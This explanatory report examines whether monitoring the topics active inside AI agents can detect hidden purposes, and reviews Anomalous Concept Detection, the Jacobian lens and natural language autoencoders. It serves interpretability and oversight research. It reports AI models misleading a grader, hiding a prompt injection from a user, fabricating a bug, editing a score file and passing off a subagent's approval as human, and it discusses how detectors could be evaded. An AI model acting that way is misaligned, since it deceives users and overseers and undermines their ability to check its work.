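# Detecting off-task thinking in AI agents as a warning sign

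## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Off-task thinking is processing in an AI agent that concerns subjects its assigned task does not call for. One proposal in AI safety treats it as a warning sign. An overseer would read which topics are active inside the model while it works, compare them with what the job normally involves, and send unusual runs to a reviewer. The aim is to catch a model pursuing something nobody asked for, ideally before it acts. The proposal belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal numbers.

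Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in booking software that puts an appointment made in Tokyo on the wrong day in London. The agent opens the files, runs the tests, edits a function and runs the tests again. Meanwhile, a tool attached to the model lists the topics active in it. The list includes "timezone" and "test", as expected, but also "credential", "upload" and "monitor", words the agent has not typed. The agent may be looking for passwords and a way to send them somewhere, while taking account of the software that monitors it. Or the project may simply keep a database password in a settings file, upload its test results to a server and contain a module called "monitor", and the list alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

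### Inside the model and on the page

In this report, an agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a browser. Its assigned task is what the user and the operator (the company that deploys it) have asked for, including whatever their instructions plainly imply. For example, if the agent is asked to fix a bug, opening the test file is part of the task even if nobody mentioned it.

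A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, it passes a long list of numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the list to compute an update and adds it to the list, and the model uses the final list to score each possible next token. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe this list as a memory that all the layers share. An activation is the state of that memory at one layer and one position. People can't interpret an activation by looking at it, so researchers build tools to translate it. A tool's readout is the topics or words it reports as present. Gurnee and colleagues introduce a tool called the Jacobian lens, which returns the words that an activation would make the model more likely to produce, on average over many contexts.

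Some of a model's reasoning can be read without such a tool. Most current agents write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language before or between their actions, and an overseer can read it. There is a good argument that this text is informative when tasks are hard. The speaker in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, holds that on sufficiently difficult tasks a model has to use its written reasoning as working memory, because it could not finish the task without it. The argument doesn't cover reasoning that a model can do without writing it down, and models can do more of this as they improve. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes this point in his contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations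 Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Larger models can do more in a single forward pass (one run through the model's layers, which produces one token), so the most worrying steps might never be written down. He wants tools that read a model's internal working memory as a complement and backup to reading its chain of thought.

Such tools try to detect what is usually called hidden cognition. Paul Colognese, who writes on AI alignment, defined it in a 2024 post, *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks*, as processing that works toward some output and that an overseer cannot detect from the model's inputs and outputs. In his account, the AI produces an outcome that results from earlier computation, and an overseer who watched only its external behaviour could not have predicted that outcome. Suppose the agent's edits and notes concern nothing but dates until it sends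 a password to an outside server. The processing that led it to send the password was hidden in this sense. Colognese's own example is an AI that manages a city's energy grid and begins to put its own operational efficiency ahead of the city's needs, hiding this because its overseers would object.

The definition is very broad, as he points out. It includes the routine movement of information from one token position to another, so nearly everything a language model does is hidden cognition, and finding some is no cause for alarm. He worries about the special case of scheming, where a model deceives its overseers while it plans something they would stop. Off-task thinking only partly overlaps with hidden cognition. An agent that silently works out a timezone offset for its assigned task is doing hidden cognition that is on-task. If an agent writes "first, find the API keys" in its chain of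 thought, its thinking is off-task but not hidden.

### Anomalous Concept Detection

Hidden cognition by definition leaves no trace in behaviour, so detecting it requires looking inside the model. Reverse-engineering the whole network would work, but nobody can do that for a large model. Colognese proposed a less demanding method, also in 2024, called Anomalous Concept Detection.

He defines a concept as a unit of knowledge used to solve a task, adapting the definition from research on the chess concepts of the game-playing system AlphaZero. Someone planning a holiday, for example, uses concepts such as "airplanes" and "passports". The proposal rests on the assumption that a system does not use concepts irrelevant to what it is solving. An AI arranging a trip from the United States to Italy should need "plane", "Rome" and "money", but have little need for "photosynthesis" or "quantum mechanics".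 If an irrelevant concept turns up, the AI may also be solving something else. His standard example is an AI secretly working out how to remove its off-switch, which would activate the concept "off-switch" during an unrelated task. He does not claim that relevant and irrelevant concepts can be cleanly separated. He calls the assumption an intuition worth using and verifying, which seems reasonable given that nobody had measured it.

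The argument starts from an idealised tool that detects and interprets every concept the model uses as it runs. An overseer could use this tool to spot hidden cognition only if concepts meet two requirements. First, whenever the model computes an output, the computation must represent concepts and operate on them. Second, the concepts must be informative about which task the model is solving, in a form the overseer can detect and interpret. The second requirement is much more demanding because it depends on both the model and our instruments. For example, the concept "upload" might be active and easy to interpret, but still be very weak evidence about whether the agent is preparing to upload anything.

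In place of the ideal tool he planned to use sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many separate features, each of which can carry a label. The pipeline is short:

1. While the model runs, the autoencoders produce a list of the labelled features active in each forward pass.
2. An AI assistant receives the list, together with whatever other oversight reveals about the task the model appears to be doing, such as its outputs and its chain of thought.
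3. The assistant decides whether any feature on the list is anomalous for that task and takes action, which could mean shutting the model down.

For the date bug, the assistant would see "timezone, test, credential, upload, monitor" beside a transcript of an agent repairing a date parser, and would have to decide whether the last three belong. The pipeline gives it no data on how often "credential" comes up when an honest agent does this repair, so it relies on its own judgement. The comparison with ordinary runs is an addition to the original design. An overseer of a working agent also has the user's written request, which the overseer in the 2024 version lacked. This helps because the pipeline compares concepts with the task the model appears to be doing, and a model can influence that appearance but cannot change the request.

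### An experiment about animals

Testing these ideas requires models that are known to be doing something hidden. *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks* describes a test with two sets of models that appear from the outside to perform the same task. Only the models in the first set also perform hidden cognition that later leads to a particular outcome. A detector succeeds on a model from the first set if it raises a flag before the outcome occurs, and on a model from the second if it raises no flag. Colognese would consider ruling out training the detector on similar models, since an overseer facing a new kind of hidden cognition in deployment would have no earlier examples to learn from.

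For example, suppose a chat model receives a hidden instruction to end each answer with an animal fact related to the question. Asked what causes rainbows, it explains refraction and then adds that butterflies can see ultraviolet light. To produce that fact, the model must compute something about animals, so an animal feature should become active at or before the fact's first token. A monitor that detects this feature during an explanation of rainbows can flag it before the model mentions butterflies.

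He had not run the experiment. The largest open model he knew of with trained sparse autoencoders was GPT-2-small, which has 117 million parameters and was far too weak to follow the instruction. Even the much larger Llama 2 7B Chat could not follow it reliably in his few trials. That obstacle is now gone. Nanda reports in the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues that he and two junior researchers reproduced the core Jacobian-lens findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a capable model whose weights anyone can download.

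A good result on the animal test would still be weak evidence that the method could detect a hidden purpose such as theft. Butterflies have little to do with refraction, whereas a hidden purpose may be closely related to the task that conceals it. The instruction also mentions animals, so an animal feature might only reflect the prompt. Colognese recognized this problem and suggested deleting the animal concept from the activations as a control, to check whether the fact disappears. He also noted that the whole computation might take place in the single forward pass that produces the first token of the fact, which is not the extended planning that people mean by scheming.

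A reader commenting under the benchmarks post proposed a stricter test. Researchers would train a model to solve small knapsack problems, where one picks the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. They would also train a probe, a small classifier that looks for one chosen property, to read the solution from the model's activations. They would then train the model to refuse all such problems and check whether the probe still finds the answer. If it does, the model is presumably still solving the problem while refusing to answer, because a simple probe cannot do the computation needed to solve it. Another reader objected that a successful probe shows only that something correlated with the answer is present. The first reader seems to me to be right about knapsack problems, but the reasoning does not carry over to topics. "Credential" can be active without much computation, and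 it may be active because the agent has just read a file that contains the word.

The stated limits of Anomalous Concept Detection are candid, and there are five.

- It is often unclear whether a concept is related to a task, since an AI whose job is to protect people may use "bioweapons" in thinking about how to prevent them.
- AI systems may use concepts that humans do not have and could not interpret.
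- Judging every active concept against the task may cost a great deal of computation.
- Selecting for models that show no anomalous concepts could produce models that carry on their hidden cognition with task-related concepts only.
- The method will probably fail on sufficiently capable deceptive models, which could exploit it, so Colognese recommends it for systems at or below human level.

### What makes the idea attractive

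The overseer needs to know only the subject of the agent's thinking. A reviewer can act on "credential, upload, monitor" without knowing which credential or server is involved, or how the steps fit together. Recovering a plan from activations would take far better interpretability methods than anyone has, but recovering a subject might not.

The proposal also doesn't require anyone to list every harmful act beforehand. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explained the general principle on the podcast AXRP (2023) using the example of a widget factory. The owner doesn't really know what a bad widget is but knows that the average widget is good, so the owner measures the widgets and doesn't sell any that are several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Xu was introducing a related method, mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for outputs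 that a model produces for unusual reasons and doesn't require a human to understand those reasons. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a diamond in a vault, where the aim is to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay put from a prediction that someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to. The method has had some exploratory testing, and in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) the detectors' performance varied a good deal between models and between tasks. Reading topics is less general because it works only where a concept has a name, but it gives the reviewer a word to start from.

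The main alternative is to monitor the agent's actions. A command to upload a password file is much better evidence than the word "upload" in a readout, but monitoring actions can't reveal anything until the agent has begun to act. Testing an action monitor also relies on someone's ability to imagine harmful actions. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, OpenAI and Anthropic assess their monitors on transcripts constructed to contain the kinds of harmful action a misaligned AI might take.

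### The argument in six premises

The case for treating off-task thinking as a warning sign rests on six assumptions. Each could be false even if the others are true, and most could hold for one kind of task but not for another.

1. **An overseer can judge relevance.** For the date bug, "timezone" plainly belongs and "bioweapon" plainly does not. "Credential" depends on what is in the project's files, and a detector has to do something sensible with words like that.
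2. **Tools can read topics.** The readout has to name subjects that really are active in the model's processing, without missing many that matter or reporting many that are not there.
3. **A hidden purpose produces off-task topics.** An agent that is stealing passwords presumably has to represent passwords somewhere. One that is planting a subtle fault in the date parser may need nothing beyond dates and tests.
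4. **Ordinary runs rarely produce them.** Software is full of credentials, uploads and monitors. If honest agents bring these up in every fifth bug fix, the reviewers will soon stop looking.
5. **An alert should change what the overseer believes and does.** The sceptics behind *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt the second half of this, on the grounds that we would not know what to do if we caught an AI having dangerous thoughts. For a single coding run there are at least some obvious moves, such as stopping the agent and changing the passwords. What to do about the model itself is a harder matter.
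6. **The signal holds under pressure.** A model with a reason to hide might keep its processing close to the vocabulary of its task, and a developer who trains a model on the detector's alerts might teach it to do exactly that.

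## When a thought is irrelevant to the task

The first premise is that an overseer can judge whether a topic is relevant to a task. Whether a word like "credential" is relevant depends on the task and on how "relevant" is defined.

### Three definitions of relevance

A topic could be relevant because nobody could do the task without it, because competent workers on the task usually think of it, or because the instructions permit it. Consider three jobs. One is the date bug in the booking software. Another is to rotate an API key, which means replacing the secret string that one program uses to log in to another and cancelling the old string. The last is the date bug again, except that somebody has left a working password in one of the project's files, where anyone with a copy of the code can read it. For "credential", the definitions give these answers:

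| Job | Does the task need it? | Do competent workers usually think of it? | Do the instructions permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the date bug | No | Rarely, unless the tests need a login | They don't mention it |
| Rotate an API key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fix the date bug in a project with a leaked password | No | Yes, once they have seen the password | Reporting it, probably; using it, no |

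Under all three definitions, the topic "credential" is relevant to rotating the key. It is useless as a warning sign during that task because it will be active throughout, whether the agent rotates the key honestly or also keeps a copy for itself.

The definitions give different results for the leaked password. The password has nothing to do with the date bug, so by the standard of necessity, an agent that notices it is thinking off-task. A detector built on that standard would flag the agent even though it was doing what the user wanted. Most programmers who found a live password in a shared file would stop and think about it, and a good one would tell the user.

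Necessity also fits badly with results from interpretability tools. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a model read lists of 80 words while the researchers watched the readout of the Jacobian lens (J-lens). When all the words came from one family, such as animals, nearly the whole family appeared in the readout after the first few items, including animals the model had not yet reached. If "password" behaves the same way, "credential" and "login" could appear with it. A topic can even be active without the model using it. The word "Spanish" appeared about equally often whether a model had to name the language of a Spanish passage or just continue it. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model, its answer about the language changed, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Colognese assumed that a system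 does not *use* irrelevant concepts. Even if that is true, a list of active topics would still contain plenty of them.

Permission is the right standard for actions, but it works poorly for thoughts. A user who asks an agent to fix a date bug does not list the subjects it may think about. If every subject the user didn't rule out counted as relevant, "bioweapon" would be relevant to the date bug. Banning topics explicitly could make things worse. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude models to copy out a sentence while ignoring an unrelated concept. The concept was active much less often than when they told the models to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it, which gave a rate of about zero. Blunter wording ("don't think about X") suppressed the concept even less. So an agent that obeys the instruction "do not touch any credentials" may have the concept of credentials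 active because of that instruction.

That leaves usual practice, which an overseer can measure by running honest agents on similar jobs and counting how often the thought appears. The count depends on how the overseer describes the job. Thoughts about passwords are unusual in date fixes generally but normal in date fixes on this project, so the comparison has to account for the files the agent has opened. If the comparison runs all come from one model, any faults they share will count as usual practice, including faults a competent agent wouldn't have. Even so, it is probably most workable to use usual practice, given the files opened, to decide when to raise an alert, and to use permission to judge what the agent did next.

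### Where off-task topics come from

Suppose the overseer judges correctly that a topic is off-task. The overseer still doesn't know why it was active, and there are at least five possible reasons:

- The agent has just read some text about it.
- It concerns the agent's own situation, such as tests, graders or monitors.
- It is a reaction to something, such as concern or an objection.
- It is an accident of training.
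- The agent is pursuing another objective.

Only another objective is what the proposal sets out to catch.

The most mundane explanation, and probably the most common, is that the agent recently read related text. In the word-list experiment, a family of words stayed active until words from another family appeared, then disappeared from the readout within a few words. "Credential" might likewise appear while the agent reads a settings file and fade when it returns to the date parser. An overseer can check for this by searching the recent text for the word. A match makes the innocent explanation more likely but doesn't rule out theft, because an agent stealing a credential would also have to read it first.

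Thoughts about the agent's situation are more ambiguous. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) studies them with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models in which one turns an activation into a short text and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text. In one example, from the training of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told to complete a task without macros, which are shorthand commands that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. According to the NLA's text, the model was reasoning about a grader and treating that line as a way to mislead it, though none of this appeared in what the model wrote. Thinking about the grader was worrying in that case. But the NLA texts for Claude Opus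 4.6 also sometimes mentioned SWE-bench, a standard set of coding problems, by name while the model was working on it, and recognising a well-known test is not misconduct. Models notice that they may be in a test often enough that an overseer would have to allow for it in any baseline.

Reactions can be a sign that the model is working well. In another J-lens example, a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said the pain had gone. While the model was still reading that sentence, before the user's request, its readout contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose was 1,000 milligrams, the readout contained "safely", "safe" and "maximum" instead. The user had not asked whether the dose was safe, but anyone would want the model to consider it.

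### Four cases without a rival objective

The most instructive case involves a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in a model's reading material to manipulate the model. During a test of an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, a user invited the model to look up whatever it was most curious about. It searched for news of interpretability research. An auditing program, playing the search tool, returned invented stories that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model didn't mention the stories and described encouraging progress in the field. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the invented stories, the readout was full of words such as "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison".

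The user had asked an idle question, so those words were off-task. They were also correct, and any company that deploys agents would like them to recognise planted text. But the model then gave the user a false account of the search results, knowing the user could not see them. For this reason, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 (the report on testing and safety that accompanies the model) called this the most concerning single example of deception-related behaviour seen during the model's training. Anthropic's researchers also examined the transcript with a sparse autoencoder. Before the reply, features they had labelled "ignoring prompt injections" and "holding back one's true thoughts" were both active. They found the same pattern in a number of other training transcripts, including one where the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. They think training against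 prompt injections had taught the model to leave suspicious material out of its answers. They did not find the episode particularly concerning in itself, though they did not like that the model represented the omission as concealment from the user. An alert on "injection" would therefore have led a reviewer to a transcript worth reading, even though the model was right to identify the text as an injection.

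In a simpler example, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 role-play 40 characters, including a demon, a parent and a poet. At the start of the model's turn, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the readout. They did not when the model answered as Claude, or when the researchers ran the same transcripts through the base model (the version before it is trained to act as an assistant). "Disclaimer" appeared nowhere in the transcripts, so the model was not echoing its input. The researchers interpret the words as a sign that the model keeps track of playing a part. A user who asks for a poet has not asked the model to do this, but it seems harmless.

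In the disfavoured-choice experiment, an objection appeared in the readout that the model did not express in its reply. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the opening of its reply so that it appeared to have picked the option it disfavoured. Right after the forced choice, "BUT" in capitals was prominent in the readout. It was much weaker when they forced the preferred option or a factual error. The model still argued for the disfavoured option in 88% of cases, but when the forced opening was a plain mistake, such as a wrong capital city, it defended the mistake only 3% of the time.

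An overseer looking for hidden cognition would want to find a gap between what is active inside a model and what it writes, but here the gap exists because the researchers supplied the model's words. A similar gap could arise in ordinary work. If a user insists on a date library that the agent would not have chosen, the agent may comply while its objection remains active, which is also how a good contractor behaves.

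The remaining case was a real fault, in which early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. The NLA texts suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was "really" something else. In the Russian case, the prompt mentioned vodka, but the NLA texts referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different reply language, the NLA texts referred to that language well before the model began writing in it, and almost never referred to other foreign languages.

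Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found data of that kind. NLA texts often get details wrong, so the researchers advise reading them for recurring themes. The training data was separate evidence for the Russian theme. An alert on "Russian" would have helped developers fix the model. But an overseer who took the topic as proof of scheming, because it was persistent, unrelated to the request and followed by strange behaviour, would have been wrong, since there was no hidden purpose behind it.

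These examples show that a topic can be clearly off-task yet unrelated to any other objective. They can't show how alerts on ordinary coding work would divide among the five sources, because researchers found them while looking for striking readouts.

### Sabotage that stays on topic

The opposite failure is worse for the proposal because there may be no alert. Suppose the agent fixing the date bug wants to harm the company that uses the software. It writes a parser that works every day except the one when the clocks change, and leaves that day out of the tests. To plan this, it needs to think about dates, clock changes and tests. An honest programmer would also need to think about these topics, would usually do so, and would be allowed to.

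There is a little evidence that misconduct can stay within the vocabulary of its task. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade shares on inside information, then compared the sparse-autoencoder features active when it made the trade with those active when it refused. The features that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns", which are expected in a model that trades shares. The difference may have come from the wording of the prompts or answers, and these independent researchers call their findings preliminary. Still, a search for topics unrelated to the task would have missed the features that best separated trades from refusals.

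Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release offers better examples, because the model was doing agentic work. In one session, it was asked to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system. When it couldn't, it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. In another, it had to improve a system's performance score and edited the file that held the score. In a third, it had a subagent (a second agent working under it) approve its action, then treated the approval as a human's. A list of the subjects in these runs would have included kernels, scores and approvals, which were all part of the work.

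But the J-lens readouts also contained "panic" at the comma where the model turned towards fabricating the bug, and "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. "Manipulation" appeared as it wrote the false scores, and "fake" and "fraud" appeared as it wrote the message passing off the approval.

### Topic and stance

"Fake" and "manipulation" describe the model's stance more than its topic. Its stance is how it treats the subject: as true or false, as something to do or avoid, or as something to show or hide. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why a list of topics leaves this out. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete sentence would not identify the stance, because a system can hold the same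 content as a belief, a goal or a supposition. For example, an agent representing "the password leaves the building" could want this to happen, fear it or be imagining it in order to prevent it, and the topic would be "password" in each case.

Stance words such as "secretly" and "fraud" may therefore matter more than topics when the sabotage is on-topic. An overseer could also look for the same words in a date fix and a tax return, whereas the list of unrelated topics changes with every job. In models that researchers have deliberately trained to cheat at coding, such words are active even on innocent requests.

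A lie and a true answer about the same fact make a cleaner test, since the topic is the same in both. *Rift* (2026) describes such a test on two small models, Qwen-7B and Phi-3. The researchers used facts that the models knew but chose to lie about when they had a reason to, and the models made up the false answers themselves. Each lie was compared with a truthful answer about the same fact, given when the prompt asked the model to help a teammate. Residual rank, a number computed from the model's activations, was higher for every lie than for the matching truthful answer. Telling the models to hide the deception did not lower it. The sample was small, with 24 lies from one model and 11 from the other. Longer prompts can also raise residual rank. The paper gives this warning about the instruction to conceal, but it would also apply to any difference in length between the lying and truthful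 prompts. If the result holds up, a model's stance, such as whether it means to deceive, can be detected in its activations even when the topic stays the same, although a reviewer would learn much less from a high number than from a word describing the thought.

There is also evidence against relying on stance words. DeLeeuw and colleagues also had 38 models play a party game in which a player with a secret role does better by lying about it, and all of them lied at least once. They examined one model using ready-made sparse-autoencoder features. The features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive during the lies, and only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. In a larger Llama model, turning down features with deception labels did not stop the lying, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model mentioning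 bananas. The deception labels may be inaccurate, since another AI model wrote the labels automatically. Even if that is the reason, an overseer using these tools today can trust the banana label more than the deception labels.

Signs of deception can also be false alarms. Anthropic found that a "fraud/deception" feature in Opus 4.5 was often active when the model played a human character, including in a harmless exercise for a user practising call-centre conversations. Deception words can also reflect a discrepancy the model has detected. In a test of Opus 4.6, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model gave 491 and did not mention the tool's mistake. The NLA texts referred to deception only when the model wrote its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model was registering the mismatch, since a plan to deceive should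 have shown up earlier.

"Fake" appeared both when Opus 4.5 correctly identified the planted news stories and when Opus 4.6 invented a kernel bug. The J-lens returns separate words without showing how they connect, so a reviewer cannot tell from the readout alone whether the model is thinking that something it has read is fake or that it is about to fake something. The word's position helps, because "fake" on a search result means something different from "fake" on the verb that begins an edit. Programmers also call a stored password or key a "secret" and a stand-in component a "fake" or a "mock", so an honest agent that builds a fake clock to test the date parser will probably have "fake" active while it writes the code.

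## Reading the topic of a model's thinking

The second premise requires a tool that can identify the subjects an agent is thinking about, including ones nobody thought to ask about. The tool must be accurate enough, and use little enough compute, to be practical on long runs. It doesn't have to recover a whole thought, such as what the agent means to do with a credential.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* derives the J-lens readout in four steps. The readout consists of the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce.

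1. Take the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A small change to it passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activation at that position and at every later position $t'$.
2. For small changes the effect is approximately linear, so a matrix can describe it. This matrix, the Jacobian, records how much each number in the final activation moves when each number in the earlier one moves.
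3. Average the Jacobians over positions and over a thousand short texts that resemble the model's training data. This gives one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

4. To read a new activation, multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own last step, which rescales the result and uses a matrix $W_U$ to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

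$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

The averaging in step 3 separates a concept from the use the model is making of it. For example, to complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider first. An activation that represents a spider pushes the model towards "8" here, so a Jacobian from this prompt alone would combine the spider with the leg count. Few of the thousand texts are likely to be about counting legs, so averaging over all of them leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model say "spider" at some point. Similarly, "credential" can appear in a readout when the agent is not about to type it.

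Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the readout at intermediate layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. So the words in the readout often correspond to something the model uses, at least when it has to combine two facts.

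An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies the model's last step directly to the intermediate activation. This assumes that every layer represents information in the same coordinates as the final one, which is reasonable near the end of the network but less so in earlier layers. When the model answered a question with "red" by way of "Mars", the J-lens readout went from "color" to "Mars" to "red" across successive layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but in earlier ones it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

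A third method, the tuned lens, trains a separate map for each layer to predict the model's final output. It returned "red" from early on and mostly skipped "Mars", a serious fault in a tool meant to find concepts missing from a model's output. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three methods on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, and the J-lens recovered the concepts most reliably on every set. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets, and the researchers still consider the logit lens very useful in practice. These results all come from Claude models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect, so the reproduction on Qwen that Neel Nanda reported is important.

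### What the J-lens can miss

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can only identify concepts that a single token names. When Sonnet 4.5 considered blackmail in a test scenario, the readout contained "black". For a question that depended on photosynthesis, the closest token in the readout was "phot". A human reviewer might complete these words, but a filter searching for "blackmail" would find nothing. Phrases are also split, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words.

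Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. One, the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes passages that lead up to it without using it, and the researchers average the model's activations at the end of those passages. The template lens recovered concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, whereas the J-lens did much worse on longer concepts. But someone has to choose the vocabulary beforehand, each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, and some irrelevant words turned up so often that the researchers had to remove them.

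The oracle lens produces short phrases that are not drawn from a fixed list. In the blackmail scenario, its output at an innocuous token in an email's sign-off included "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". A reviewer would learn far more from these phrases than from "black". However, the lens requires training two extra models, and the researchers have built it only for Haiku 4.5.

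J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read what is there. They also can't make sense of some readouts from the later layers, and they haven't measured how often this happens.

More worryingly, the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, meaning how much they differ from one another. The J-space is the part of an activation that can be built from a small number of J-lens directions, usually no more than 25. Much of the remainder appears to be grammar and bookkeeping, such as tracking the first digit of a page range in a citation, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that the lens misses nine-tenths of the model's thinking. When Gurnee and colleagues split the representations of various concepts into two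 parts, the J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance. Yet swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

Still, some important processing bypasses the J-space. A model continuing a passage with fixed-width lines has to track how many characters it has written. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked for the length of a line in the same passage, numbers appeared at twenty positions. The model had been using the count all along, but the count entered the J-space only when the model had to report it or calculate with it. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that a misbehaviour practised often enough could become automatic in the same way, and they do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient.

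The J-space also has limited room for unrelated subjects. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any given comma, and one or two at any single layer. In another test, a model copied a sentence while holding a concept in mind and solving an arithmetic problem. At tokens where either the concept or the arithmetic was active, the other was active 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control. An agent working out a timezone offset might therefore have "credential" active only between calculations, and an overseer who read every hundredth token could easily miss it.

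### Natural language autoencoders

An NLA produces sentences, which avoids the single-token problem. Both of its models begin as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser, which writes the description, receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt. The reconstructor stops at the layer the activation came from and receives only the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimise the squared distance between the original activation $h$ and the reconstruction:

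$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $AV$ is the verbaliser, $z$ is the text it writes and $AR$ is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to better reconstructions.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained. The reconstructor would score 0 by guessing the average activation every time, and 1 by reconstructing every activation perfectly. Their NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8, but this does not mean that the text names 60–80% of the active topics. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance, so a verbaliser could in principle leave out a brief thought about credentials and lose very little reward.

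The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers ask Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and first train both models on the summaries it writes. After this stage alone, the reconstructions explain about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. However, this stage also trains the verbaliser on another model's guesses about how models think, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

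The finished NLAs showed little sign of a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### Wrong details, right themes

NLA texts contain many invented details, which the researchers call confabulation. For a rhyming couplet about a rabbit and a carrot, one text quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

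Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract checkable claims from NLA texts and compare them with the passages the activations came from. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking any one claim. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so more training of the same kind probably won't solve the problem.

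This pattern suits the proposal, which needs only the theme. If the NLA text for the agent's activation mentions copying a cloud password from a file called "settings.yaml", the overseer can discard the filename and password type, keep "credentials", and count that theme only if it recurs over several tokens. An NLA may be good enough for this even if it would be unreliable for reconstructing a plan.

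However, the researchers could check only claims about the text the model was reading. Overseers are most interested in topics that the text doesn't explain, and nobody knows whether the verbaliser is equally reliable about those. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model and may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. If an activation represents a settings file, for example, the verbaliser might mention passwords because such files often hold them, which would create a false alarm about a topic that overseers are looking for.

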